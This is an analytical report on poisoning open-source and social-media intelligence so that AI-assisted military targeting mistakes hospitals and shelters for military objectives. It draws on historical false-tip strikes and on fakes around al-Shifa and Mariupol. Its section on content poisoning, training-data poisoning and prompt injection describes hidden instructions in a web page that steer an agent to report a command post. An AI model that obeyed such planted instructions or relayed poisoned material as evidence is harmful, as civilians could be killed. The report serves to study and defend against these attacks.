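# Poisoning open-source and social-media intelligence to make civilian sites look like military targets

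## How a place becomes a target, and what public sources contribute

Open-source intelligence is intelligence drawn from public material such as social-media posts, news, maps and commercial satellite images. Armed forces were reading enemy newspapers long before the internet, but there is now more material than people can read, and several militaries use AI systems to sort it, translate it and combine it with secret sources. Some of these systems also help staff decide what to attack. An adversary can plant false posts, pictures or reports about a hospital, shelter or aid convoy to try to make the software and the people who rely on it mistake it for a military target. This is a form of content poisoning, which means placing false material where an AI system will process it as evidence, without tampering with the system itself. The adversary may want the target destroyed, or may want the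 outcry that follows when a foreign air force bombs a hospital.

Whether this poisoning can work depends on how a place gets onto a target list and how much public material counts in that process.

### Military objectives and civilian objects

The law of war classes every object as either a military objective or a civilian object. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, defines a military objective as an object that both contributes effectively to military action, by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. Any other object is civilian. For example, an ammunition depot is a military objective, while a village bakery is a civilian object.

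Most of the difficulty comes from the word "use". Soldiers who fire mortars from a schoolyard can turn the school into a military objective for as long as they fight from it. Classifying a building therefore depends on what people are doing there at a particular time, and a photograph of the roof is seldom enough to establish that. Hospitals have further protection, which they lose only when someone uses them for acts harmful to the enemy, and then generally only after the attacker has given a warning that is ignored.

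A commercial data centre is hard to classify as civilian or military. The same racks may store hospital records and bank accounts and supply computing power that an army rents, and nothing on the outside shows the proportions. In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that Iran had aimed drones and missiles at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. The law-of-war scholars Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, warn that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how well to protect them may determine the risk to civilians once fighting starts.

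In a statement connected with a lawsuit over an AI data centre in Mississippi, Stanley called data-centre capacity a strategic tool and not merely commercial infrastructure, Utility Dive reported. Planners on the other side could quote this statement by a US official to support treating such a building as a military objective.

### The path to a strike

Armies describe the targeting process differently, but most versions include the same steps. Staff collect information, assess what people use a place for, nominate it as a target, check it against a list of protected places and pass it to a lawyer. A commander then approves or refuses the strike, and if it is approved, a crew carries it out. A hypothetical hospital on the edge of a town that two armies are fighting over illustrates where public material enters this process.

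Targeting staff begin with drone and satellite images, intercepted calls, informants' reports and public information. For a hospital, much of the public information is routine, such as a web page listing its departments and telephone numbers, its pin on a commercial map, or a local news item about a new ward. Some comes from people nearby, who may mention ambulances or armed men at the gate.

Analysts then decide what the building is for. Public material can help because a satellite image may show a truck in the yard but not whether it carries bandages or shells. Relatives' posts about visiting hours and an aid group's figures on operations performed suggest a working hospital. A soldier's selfie from a ward full of rifles, or a news report that the doctors left in spring and troops moved in, suggests military use. A hospital that has stopped posting may have closed or may have lost its electricity.

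If the analysts conclude that a military unit works from the building, someone writes a target nomination, which proposes a person or place as a target, subject to review and approval. It gives the location, the supposed function and what a strike would achieve. A post that was central to the assessment may be reduced to half a sentence in the nomination, so the next readers see the conclusion but not the social-media account that made the claim.

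Staff then check the site against the no-strike list, a military register of places, such as hospitals and schools, whose status protects them from attack. Public sources help to build this list, because health ministries and aid groups publish where their buildings are. If the list lacks a clinic that opened last year, a map or a local news item may be the only warning. Staff who believe that fighters are using a listed hospital can ask for authority to lift its protection, and they may well rely on the same evidence that led to the nomination. The list is therefore better at preventing attacks on forgotten hospitals than attacks based on false beliefs about known ones.

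A legal adviser considers whether the place meets the definition of a military objective, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive against the military advantage, and which precautions are feasible. Doubt about a normally civilian place counts in favour of civilian status (see the section on the law of war). Published patient numbers can inform the estimate of harm, but the lawyer works mostly from the facts in the file. After approval, the crew may check the place once more on live video, and a new post showing families in the courtyard could still stop the strike if someone saw it in time. After the strike, public posts are often among the first evidence of whom it hit.

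This process can take days. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, describe the US planning cycle for air strikes, which needs 72 hours of lead time and includes a stage for target development and nomination. Forces act much faster when a target is moving or an attack seems imminent.

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story from a group that records civilian harm, follows one such hurried case. Software that scans satellite images for changes flags a disused community centre because unmarked trucks come and go. The army tracks phones that enter the area, and the machine translation of one text message contains the words "launching soon". The phone's owner scores seven out of ten for likely membership of the opposing army, based partly on posts on Telegram and Facebook and partly on the owner's online connections. The analyst has only three minutes,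 too little time to check whether the posts are authentic or the translations right, so the analyst skips the remaining evidence and confirms the score. A drone then films people loading crates, and the analyst recommends a strike.

The story is fiction and is not evidence of how often such things happen, although Airwars says advanced militaries already use the technology in it. In the story, posts help to classify a person, and the person's presence then helps to classify the building, a route that is easy to miss.

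### The AI systems now in the path

An AI decision-support system is software that processes data and gives commanders assessments or options, while a person formally decides. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme started in 2017 to analyse drone video with software. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, an Army corps first tried the system in August 2020, without much success, but had made it central to its targeting by 2022.

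*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a detailed public description of the system. On the user's screen, a yellow box marks an object that a computer-vision model has detected in satellite or drone footage. In the same program, the user confirms or rejects the label, compares the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The sources CSIS mentions include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Language models handle text. One tool, Maven Threads, lets users analyse documents they upload, and another provides assistants that answer questions.

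CSIS judges that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, but its evidence is mainly about speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, though this comparison does not give an error rate.

Stanley testified in May 2026 that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury and had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that the 13,000 strikes took 38 days, or about 340 a day. Harper also reported that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including reserves. Terrill (2026), in *US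 Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, gives an official figure for Maven of about 6 million pages of text a day.

These numbers come from the Pentagon itself, and they do not show how many of the targets software found first. Still, no staff can read 6 million pages a day, so software will probably process any false text in them before a person reads it.

The clearest documented case of AI reading public material for a military unit is smaller. In 2024 the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, about 2,500 people on three ships in the Pacific, tested generative AI on thousands of unclassified articles, reports, images and videos from the countries where it operated. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, an extract from a 2025 report in MIT Technology Review, describes one captain using language models to translate and summarize foreign news and another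 using AI to help write daily and weekly intelligence reports. Vannevar Labs, which makes intelligence software for the Pentagon, supplied the AI. The company's website (Vannevar Labs, 2025) quotes one of the captains on a tool that filtered foreign media for every mention of the unit and summarized the results for regular briefings to commanders.

Neither account describes targeting. The Marines wanted to know about local threats and how foreign media covered them. But Maven's inputs include intelligence reports, and a report that a model helped write from foreign news may look the same as one an analyst wrote unaided.

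The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, unveiled the Agent Network on 25 June 2026. The network relies on what may be called intelligence agents, AI systems that search, read and combine sources over many steps and report a conclusion to military users. MeriTalk, a trade publication, lists operational planning and "predictive targeting" among the network's intended uses. On its AI site, the Department of War says the project runs from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

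The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan defence intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders within seconds. The department also says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Soldier Systems (2026) reported that the office responsible became the Super Intelligence Office in November.

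That assurance covers the final decision but not how far the agents shape the options a commander chooses from. Someone who receives options in seconds may have no quick way to see which sources they are based on. Oversight of the agents is also uncertain. Stanley counted more than 60,000 AI agents on the department's general-purpose platform by May 2026. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites a Pentagon intelligence security official, not directly attached to Agent Network, as saying that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge.

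### How much is known about social media

Neither Stanley's testimony nor the Agent Network announcement mentions social media. Stanley did tell Congress that the Maven team had met Central Command's requests for "commercial data" in under 24 hours, but that term could cover many kinds of data.

Sources outside government make bolder claims. *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, lists social media and data brokers among the sources Maven searches, but cites no official source for this. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give social-media feeds and information pulled directly from the internet as examples of what decision-support systems take in. Maven was their baseline case, which suggests that it may take in such data, but they say they are not trying to detail everything Maven does. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026),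 in *Stop Saying "AI"*, say that a different Palantir product, MetaConstellation, can combine satellite and radar data with social-media posts, relying on Palantir's own product page.

Grok is a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose sister business is the social network X. Utility Dive reported that, according to Stanley, a government version of Grok works inside Maven and contributed to the strikes on Iran. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, on xAI's "real-time content advantages", which suggests that the Pentagon may be interested in live posts from X. Neither official said that Grok reads such posts inside Maven, and Maven's language models run on classified networks, which may not have a live link to public websites.

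A direct feed of posts into Maven is plausible but undocumented. Public posts more likely arrive second-hand, through reports that analysts write from public material and documents that users upload. This is also inference, but it rests on functions that the public descriptions confirm. The indirect route might serve an adversary just as well as a feed, because a claim inside an official report has lost most of the signs that would have made a reader suspicious.

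### Content poisoning, training-data poisoning and prompt injection

Suppose an intelligence agent wrongly reports a command post in the basement of the invented hospital. The cause could be an honest mistake, or it could be one of several manipulations that call for different remedies.

Content poisoning means planting false posts, a doctored picture or a fake news item about the hospital in sources the agent will read. The agent reads this material, as it was designed to, and may summarize it accurately. Technicians who inspect the model afterwards find nothing wrong with it, because the fault is in the material it read.

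Training-data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, so the fault lies in the model. In this case, someone tampered with the training examples months or years earlier, and the model now tends to mistake buildings like this hospital for headquarters, even if every public post about the hospital is true. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, gives the comparable example of image classifiers that learn from contaminated terrain data and then misread the battlefield.

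Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them. A web page about the hospital might look harmless to a visitor but contain hidden instructions for the agent to report a command post there. A filter that searches for instructions might catch this, but it would miss an ordinary false post, which contains no instructions.

The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* makes another distinction, between "operational-level" poisoning, which affects military sensors and targeting systems, and "content-level" poisoning, which affects civilian data and information. False material about a hospital fits both categories because it circulates as civilian information and affects a targeting system.

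*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, October 2024) examined the use of commercial AI models for military intelligence and targeting. According to Defense One's summary (2024), it argued that such tools would make it more likely that bad data would turn civilians into targets, and that adversaries could easily game the tools. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, November 2026) treated data corruption as a military strategy that the spread of AI analysis has made possible.

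These are warnings, and as of early December 2026 there is no publicly documented case in which planted public material led an AI system to a strike on a civilian site. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, discussed in the section on human review, involved a wrong classification but no known deception. Perhaps nobody has tried, or reviewers caught the attempts. A case may also exist but remain hidden, because targeting files are secret, a force that was deceived has strong reason to keep quiet, and the posts may no longer be online. Strikes on civilian sites that followed older kinds of false information are much better documented, and some happened before any of this software existed.

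## Earlier strikes on civilian sites that followed false information

In some of these earlier strikes, a local source seems to have lied to the attacking force to have a rival killed. In others, soldiers made an honest mistake, or the two sides still disagree about who was in the building. It can be hard to tell which happened, because the attacking force usually investigates itself and keeps the evidence secret, while its critics may have interests of their own.

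Many of the allegations of lying come from Afghanistan after the US invasion of 2001. The news agency IPS reported that the American military had failed to build its own networks of reliable agents there and was willing to use lethal force on tips from dubious sources. Alston's *Mission to Afghanistan* (2009), a report for the UN on unlawful killings, described civilians who died in house raids after false tips. Foreign intelligence services carried out these raids, and no government or military command took responsibility for them. The Afghanistan Independent Human Rights Commission's *From Hope to Fear* (2008) found no systematic attempt by Afghan and foreign forces to evade their duties to civilians, but warned that poor coordination among the forces and with local authorities might lead them to act on unreliable sources.

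### The Paktia convoy, 2001

On 20 December 2001, US aircraft bombed a convoy in Paktia province, in south-eastern Afghanistan. The Pentagon said the vehicles carried Taliban leaders. According to MERIP's *Victims of Circumstance* (2002), survivors said they carried tribal leaders to Kabul for the inauguration of Hamid Karzai, the new interim leader. Estimates of the dead range from about 50, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Liabilities of using Afghan informants*, to 65, in Dawn's *Tribal leader warns of war over US raids*.

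Suspicion fell on Padshah Khan Zadran, often called Pacha Khan, a warlord and longtime rival of some of the elders. According to RFE/RL (2002), survivors said that his fighters had stopped the convoy at a roadblock minutes before the bombing. An exile from Paktia told The Christian Science Monitor that a rival leader had forced the vehicles off the main road and into the mountains, and residents claimed that this rival had also given the Pentagon the false information. If these accounts were right, the rival also made the false information more believable, because a line of vehicles on a mountain track looks more like fleeing fighters than the same vehicles on the road to the capital.

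The Independent reported that Pacha Khan's brother denied anyone in the family had informed on the convoy and said the dead were Osama bin Laden's Arab fighters. US officials also defended the choice of target.

Afghan government sources and tribal elders blamed Pacha Khan for another strike, on a wedding party at Qila-Niazi. In Time's *When Bad Information*, a chieftain named Saifullah Khan describes Pacha Khan telephoning the Americans, pointing out a village and saying that everyone there was al-Qaeda. Dawn's *Afghan horror toll of US bombing* quotes Haji Saifullah, the head of Paktia's tribal council and probably the same man, as complaining that the Americans "just bomb without any search". But Pacha Khan was then lobbying to add Paktia to the territory he controlled, so the province's elders had a reason to want the Americans to drop him, and their accusation may be as unreliable as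 the tips they accused him of giving. Western diplomats and Afghan intelligence sources told Time that informants had tricked US special forces into bombing tribal enemies, though these sources may have been relying on the elders. Deliberate deception seems the likeliest explanation for the convoy strike, but the evidence is accusations in the press, not the findings of an inquiry.

### Azizabad, 2008

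The raid on Azizabad, a village in the western province of Herat, is much better documented, partly because US senators later investigated the security companies involved. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Role and Oversight of Private Security Contractors in Afghanistan* (2010) describes two warlords who supplied guards to ArmorGroup, a company protecting the nearby Shindand airbase. ArmorGroup called them Mr White and Mr Pink. Mr Pink shot Mr White dead in December 2007, and Mr White's brother, known as Mr White II, took over the business.

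American troops heard that both surviving warlords were working with the Taliban. White II told ArmorGroup's team leader that Pink had joined the Taliban. US forces nominated Pink as a target, but the NATO-led command rejected the nomination because it lacked reports from human sources, and one Marine officer considered Pink only a "low level thug". Meanwhile, an Army sergeant heard that White II was passing his ArmorGroup earnings to Taliban commanders, but could not act on the claim because it came from a single source.

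On 21 August 2008 two informants, whom the Army called Romeo and Juliet, said that a Taliban commander named Mullah Sadeq would meet other commanders and fighters that night at White II's home. Marines confirmed that Sadeq was on the target list. A Marine officer emailed a colleague, who replied that White II was Sadeq's uncle and that Sadeq wanted his help with some kind of deal, which matched an earlier report from the informants. Romeo and Juliet came back in the afternoon with details of the meeting's security, and telephoned that night to say that Sadeq had arrived. The troops then received final approval.

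The colleague's email made such a meeting more plausible but did not confirm that it was happening. The troops' only sources for that seem to have been the informants and whoever was supplying them. The committee published its report with deletions, so there may have been others.

A raid on a false tip can provoke resistance that seems to confirm the tip. As US and Afghan troops approached the village, people there opened fire. A gunship and a drone then attacked for two to three hours, according to Human Rights Watch's *Investigation into US Airstrikes in Azizabad, Shindand district, Afghanistan* (2009). The gunfire must have looked like proof that the tip was right, and the Marine team leader said it was the heaviest resistance the team had met in seven months. But White II's men worked as armed guards, and Alston notes that many Afghans slept beside their guns for fear of intruders and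 were likely to shoot at anyone who broke in at night. A crowd in the village would not have proved much either, because a memorial ceremony had drawn many civilians there, some from elsewhere.

The US military first denied killing any civilians, then admitted killing five. Its initial inquiry counted five to seven civilians and 30 to 35 Taliban killed. UNAMA, the UN mission in Afghanistan, found convincing evidence of about 90 civilian deaths, including 60 children. Counts by the UN, the Afghan government and the Afghan rights commission ranged from 78 to 92. After news outlets showed video of the dead, the US commander ordered a second inquiry under Brigadier General Michael Callan. Common Dreams (2008) reported that this inquiry used 28 interviews, 236 documents and 11 videos, and found that about 55 people had died, 33 of them civilians and 22 militia fighters.

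Part of the gap between the death tolls arose because Callan assumed each grave held one body, while villagers and investigators told Human Rights Watch that several held more. Callan dismissed the higher tolls because they relied mainly on villagers' statements and limited forensic evidence, according to RFE/RL.

People in Shindand soon blamed Pink. Four days after the raid, a manager at ArmorGroup's mine-clearing arm wrote that the Americans' local source was believed to belong to Pink's militia and had pointed out White II's compound when asked where Sadeq was hiding. According to IPS, the Afghan rights commission concluded that a former business partner with a grudge against the family had passed on false information about a Taliban gathering. In February 2009, an Afghan court convicted Pink of supplying the false information and sentenced him to death, but the verdict did not stand.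 Callan rejected the story of a feud as "disingenuous, without merit", but military sources told Human Rights Watch that it was credible.

The physical evidence is inconclusive. The Senate committee lists anti-tank mines, machine guns and thousands of rounds of ammunition found at the site. Human Rights Watch says the troops confiscated only 15 weapons, at least five of them legally registered to ArmorGroup's guards. The troops also detained five men as Taliban, three of them policemen, and later released them all without charge. Human Rights Watch's *Afghanistan*, a later statement on leaked US military files, mentions a commander named Mullah Sadiq who was active in the region from October to December 2008. If this was the same man, he survived the raid, but he may have left early or never come.

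Even if Pink gave the tip because of a feud, he could have been reporting a real Taliban meeting, and the Senate committee calls the gathering a Taliban meeting. The tip that led to the Azizabad strike may have been a deliberate deception, or it may have been partly accurate and concerned a house in a village full of civilians. The public record is not strong enough to rule out either explanation.

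According to Human Rights Watch, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan revised its tactical directive in December 2008 to stress the need for two corroborating intelligence sources. Sources corroborate a claim only if they did not get it from one another or from a common origin. Two informants who arrive together with the same story, as Romeo and Juliet did, provide little more support for it than one would.

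### Kunduz, 2015

The attack on the hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, looks more like an honest error. Taliban fighters had captured the city a few days earlier. On the night of 2 October 2015, the trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) was the only building still lit, according to The Intercept's *Searching for Ground Truth in the Kunduz Hospital Bombing* (2016). Early the next morning, a US AC-130 gunship destroyed it. An Afghan health official first reported nine deaths, and a month later the count was 30. The charity's *MSF's Questions Response US Military Investigation Attack MSF Hospital Kunduz* (2016) gives a final toll of 42, including 14 of its staff.

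Afghan War News' *Kunduz Hospital Attack* reports that the gunship's crew mistook the hospital for a government compound that US forces believed the Taliban held. Just after the strike, Afghanistan's national security adviser, Hanif Atmar, separately and falsely claimed that the Taliban had occupied the hospital itself. A European diplomat's notes record Atmar as "100 percent convinced" of this, but The Week's *U.S. reportedly relied on resentful Afghan commanders in Kunduz hospital bombing* reports that no evidence supports it and that eyewitnesses contradict it.

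MSF's own review found that wounded Taliban fighters made up about half of the 130 patients. A hospital keeps its legal protection when it treats wounded fighters. emptywheel's *Medecins Sans Frontieres in Kunduz Treated 2 Higher Ranking Taliban Before Attack* (2015) quotes MSF's account of two patients who seemed to be of higher rank, because several fighters had brought them in and people kept asking when they could leave. The post speculates that these two patients gave rise to claims of a command post. Whether or not that is right, a true report that senior Taliban were in the hospital could have led an analyst to conclude wrongly that it was a military target.

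The US military had accurate information about the hospital in Kunduz. The Independent's *Kunduz hospital bombing* reports that MSF said it had assured American officers only days before the strike that the hospital was not under Taliban threat. The special forces unit that called in the strike was under attack elsewhere in the city.

US Central Command released its investigation in April 2016. SBS's *US strike on Afghan hospital in 2015 not a war crime* (2016) reported that the investigation concluded US forces had meant to hit a different building and blamed human error, equipment failure and other factors. The investigators faulted 16 members of the US military but found no war crime. MSF had asked for an independent inquiry by an international fact-finding commission, but MSF (2015) said that neither the American nor the Afghan government had yet consented.

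If the US account is right, the crew attacked the wrong building, and Atmar's claim played no part in the choice of target. The Week reported that the Americans relied on resentful Afghan commanders, which raises the possibility that local allies wanted the hospital hit and steered the strike towards it. There is little evidence for this, but the main evidence against it comes from the military that carried out the attack.

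### A former school near Raqqa, 2017

Sometimes a claim about a building is partly true. On 20 March 2017 the US-led coalition against ISIS bombed a three-storey building in the countryside near Raqqa, Syria. The coalition called it an intelligence headquarters and weapons store where more than 30 militants usually stayed, and said no civilians had been harmed. Human Rights Watch investigators visited the site several times and found that it was a former boarding school that had housed displaced families since 2011. They documented that the strike killed at least 40 civilians, including 16 children, according to Hathaway, Khan and Revkin in *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War*. Some other estimates are in the hundreds.

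The coalition first said that only ISIS used the building. It later accepted that 40 civilians had died and called the target a "militant multifunctional center". Residents agreed that ISIS had some presence there, so the dispute is about how much of the building the group used and how many families lived alongside it. Nothing suggests that an informant lied. The next section covers arguments over hospitals in Gaza and Ukraine, which raise similar problems.

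### Informants and anonymous posts compared

A handler can ask an informant how they know something, check whether their earlier tips were right, and find out who their enemies are. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sifting intelligence tips from vendettas in Afghanistan* reports that US forces in Khost spent weeks looking for Hazrat Jamal, whom they suspected of a link to a bombing. A neighbour told the reporter that Jamal was fighting a land case against local officials, some of whom worked closely with the Americans. A visitor who asked around the village could learn of this possible motive for a false tip. An analyst reading an anonymous social-media account doesn't know whose neighbours to ask, and the person behind the account may live in another country.

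Lying to an army in person also takes access and carries risks. If the elders were right, Pacha Khan could have villages bombed because the Americans took his calls. Pink spent time under a death sentence. An anonymous poster needs no relationship with the army and little money, and can open another account if a platform closes the first. Far more people can therefore try this, and each can try again after failing.

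A competent analyst should give little weight to a single anonymous post, while a call from a trusted ally could apparently bring aircraft within hours. To have the same effect, someone lying online probably has to make the claim look widely shared or get it into an official report that readers already trust.

Tips from informants were in some ways harder to check than public posts. Informants speak to their handlers in secret, so the people of Azizabad never heard the claim and could not contradict it. A public post saying that fighters have taken over a hospital may reach the hospital's staff, who can deny it, or a journalist who can visit. Analysts can compare a posted picture with satellite images of the same street. An informant may offer only their word, and armies hide informants' names to protect them, so an officer who reads the report later may not know that the source and the target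 are feuding.

An informant in the area may also know about a gathering in advance and describe real guests as fighters. A warlord with men at a roadblock can send a convoy onto a mountain track, so that what the pilots see matches the informant's account.

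## False posts, doctored pictures and fabricated satellite images

Someone in another country can post a fake picture of trucks in a hospital yard, or a made-up witness account of their arrival. Fact-checkers have traced many such fakes from the recent wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. Most documented fakes were meant to persuade the public, for example that an enemy base lay in ruins or that the victims of a strike were actors, rather than to deceive a targeting system. No public evidence connects any of them to the choice of a target.

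The same items can still reach analysts. In *Evidence Poisoning*, a guide for open-source investigators, Dekens distinguishes misinformation, which misleads the public, from the contamination of material that investigators and decision-makers later rely on. A fake may begin as misinformation and become contamination once search engines index it and other people quote it.

Exposing a fake does not settle what a site was used for. A forged photograph of rifles in a hospital ward is worthless as evidence, but the ward may still contain rifles. The arguments over al-Shifa, the largest hospital in Gaza, involved several false items and a serious dispute about military use, and people on both sides tended to treat whether the items were real and how the hospital was used as one question.

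### The supposed nurse at al-Shifa

An invented eyewitness can claim to know what drones and satellites cannot see, such as who is inside a building. In November 2023, a video spread in which a frightened woman said, in English and Arabic, that she was a nurse at al-Shifa. She said Hamas had taken over the hospital and was stealing its fuel and medicine, and urged civilians to leave. According to SBS News' *From Pallywood to US troops*, one post of the video by an Israeli journalist on 12 November drew almost 17 million views. Israeli troops entered the hospital three days later.

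Misbar's *Israel’s Fabrication Unveiled* (2023) reports that doctors at al-Shifa did not know the woman in the video. France 24's *Video of ‘nurse’ denouncing Hamas occupation of Al-Shifa hospital* (2023) concluded that the video was most likely staged. Some people who disbelieved it mistakenly named an Israeli influencer as the actress. The influencer denied it, and Haag (2023), in *No, this video of an alleged nurse in al-Shifa Hospital*, found that nobody had confirmed who the woman was. It is therefore unclear whether a government, a group of activists or one person produced the video.

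If true, the story would have suggested that fighters controlled the hospital. Stealing fuel from patients does not by itself make a hospital a military objective, but an analyst might well have added the account to a file on a place already under suspicion. The video cannot have started the suspicion of Al-Shifa, because the Israeli military had set out its case against the hospital weeks earlier, on 27 October. Nothing public suggests that the video influenced the raid.

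### Real footage from somewhere else

Genuine footage with a false caption can pass tests that check only for forgery. On the day of the raid, a 28-second clip circulated as the first footage of shooting inside al-Shifa. One user shared it and asked whether it proved that Hamas was in the hospital and fighting Israeli troops. That post had more than 560,000 views before the user deleted it. Another user posted the clip to accuse American news organisations of whitewashing what was happening there.

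A video shared as a shooting in Al-Shifa hospital showed a real shooting in Egypt ten years earlier. Alt News' *2013 Egypt hospital siege video falsely viral as shooting in Al-Shifa hospital* describes how commenters recognised the clip and linked to a copy on YouTube. The fact-checkers then found it on the channel of an Egyptian news network, whose logo was still visible in the viral version, with an upload date of 16 August 2013. The check depended on an older copy being online and on someone remembering it, so it would not have worked for previously unpublished footage.

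A second clip supposedly showed Israeli soldiers discovering an armoury in al-Shifa, which would have been much stronger evidence of military use than a gunfight. *Video Claims To Show IDF Troops Discovering Armory In Al-Shifa Hospital* (Atienza, 2023) reported that an Israeli writer had posted the same video as a seizure in Ramallah, in the West Bank. Israel had not yet captured the hospital when the false version appeared. An Israeli military spokesperson confirmed that the video was not from al-Shifa, even though finding an armoury there would have helped the military's case.

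### Whether al-Shifa had a military use

On 27 October, Israel's military spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said that five hospital buildings were directly involved in Hamas activities, that militants directed rocket attacks from tunnels beneath them, and that people could enter the tunnels from the wards. After the raid, the military published photographs of about 12 rifles, with ammunition, grenades and protective vests. It also showed a tunnel beneath the surgery building, and security-camera footage of armed men leading two hostages through the hospital on 7 October, the day Hamas attacked Israel.

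The Washington Post's *The case of al-Shifa* (2023) compared this material with satellite images and other footage. Its reporters worked out the tunnel's route frame by frame and laid it over the map Hagari had shown. None of the five buildings appeared to connect to the tunnel, and the reporters found no evidence of an entrance from the wards. Two rooms off the tunnel were bare, with no litter, clothing or other sign of recent use. Hagari said Hamas had cleared them out because it knew the troops were coming.

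The weapons are disputed too. Dawn reported on a CNN analysis that found fewer weapons visible in an Israeli military video filmed at the hospital than in footage news crews shot there later. CNN thought someone might have moved or placed weapons there before the crews arrived. This does not show that the first weapons were planted, and The Washington Post could not establish whose they were or how they got there.

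Hamas called the accusations "blatant lies", and senior medical staff in Gaza denied any military activity in their hospitals. The United States largely supported Israel's account. US intelligence agencies said in a declassified assessment, reported by the Associated Press in Newsday (2024), that they were confident Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had used the al-Shifa complex and sites beneath it to house command infrastructure, store some weapons and hold at least a few hostages. The agencies believed that Hamas members had left days before the raid and destroyed documents and electronics. They did not publish the underlying intelligence, and their assessment did not fully support Israel's claim that al-Shifa was the central headquarters.

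The UN's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry* (2024) notes that several released hostages said publicly that they had been held in a hospital, and documents an exchange of fire in and around al-Shifa during a second Israeli raid, in March 2024. According to the Washington Examiner's *UN experts accuse Israel of deliberate attacks on Gaza health care infrastructure*, the commission confirmed that there was a tunnel and a shaft but could not verify that anyone had used them for military purposes. Israel had not answered the commission's requests for information and access.

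The UN human rights office also could not verify Israel's assertions about al-Shifa, according to the UN's *Attacks on hospitals during the escalation of hostilities in Gaza* (2024). The office said that too little information was public to substantiate Israel's claims about Gaza's hospitals in general, and that some of the claims appeared to contradict what was public, according to Al-Monitor's *Gaza healthcare nearing total collapse due to Israeli strikes* (2024). Israel's mission to the UN replied that there was "ample evidence" of Hamas activity in medical facilities, VOA reported (2024).

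The most likely reading is that armed groups made some use of the complex at some point, but that the public evidence does not establish the large command centre Israel described. The timing of that use matters as much as its extent. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told The Washington Post that it was unclear when anyone had used the tunnels and the buildings. The presence of hostages in a corridor on 7 October does not show how the hospital was being used in mid-November. The nurse, the Egyptian gunfight and the Ramallah armoury have no bearing on these questions, and an analyst who discarded all three would still have found the case hard to decide.

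### Edited and generated pictures

Someone could edit a photograph of a real clinic to add a weapon, a uniform or a military sign. The unedited parts would still match other photographs of the place, so confirming the location would not expose the fake.

Professional channels do not always filter such pictures out. The German broadcaster DW found that it had received altered and AI-generated photographs, credited to a supplier called SalamPix, through picture agencies. One, from 2026, supposedly showed a Tehran street after a missile strike. DW identified nine faults in it, including gibberish in place of writing. It removed all SalamPix images from its publications and added corrections to the articles. An analyst who saw one before then, in a reputable outlet with an agency credit, would have had little reason to doubt it.

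Generated video could also show people at work, such as fighters carrying crates into a school. The nearest equivalent at al-Shifa was a film in Hagari's October briefing that was openly an animation. It showed masked militants patrolling beneath the hospital, above a warren of rooms with laptops and sleeping quarters. The film illustrated a claim but was not evidence for it, and Israel has not shown anything nearly so extensive at the site. But a viewer, or a program that describes videos, could mistake an excerpt for real footage if it had lost its original caption.

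### The Mariupol maternity hospital

In Gaza, the false items made a hospital look like a military site. After the strike on a maternity hospital in Mariupol, a Ukrainian city under Russian siege, Russian officials and media also claimed that the hospital was a military site, and they dismissed genuine pictures as fake.

On 7 March 2022, Russia's ambassador to the UN said, citing local residents, that Ukrainian forces had expelled the staff of Maternity Hospital No. 1 and set up a firing position there. Two days later, an attack wrecked the maternity wing of a different hospital, No. 3, killing three people and injuring about 17. An injured pregnant woman and her baby died later. VOA reported that on 10 March Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia had already told the Security Council that "the maternity hospital in question" was a base of the Azov battalion, a Ukrainian unit with far-right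 roots, but the hospital the ambassador had named was No. 1.

Ber (2022) examined the Russian claims one by one in *Definitely not 'staged'*. The two hospitals are in different districts, and the neighbouring buildings in photographs and videos show that No. 3 was the one attacked. An anonymous Telegram channel had claimed that Azov occupied No. 3, but neither of its two sources named that hospital. One was a man known only as Igor, whose mother worked at a maternity hospital that he did not identify. The other was a general statement by the Russian defence ministry.

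A false map entry could do the same damage as this mix-up. If someone labelled a clinic as a barracks, or put a hospital's name on the wrong building, a true report about one place would be treated as evidence against another, and staff who used the map to check a no-strike list could miss the error. In Mariupol the confusion arose in speeches, not on a map, but the remedy would similarly be to compare the buildings in the pictures with the place on the ground.

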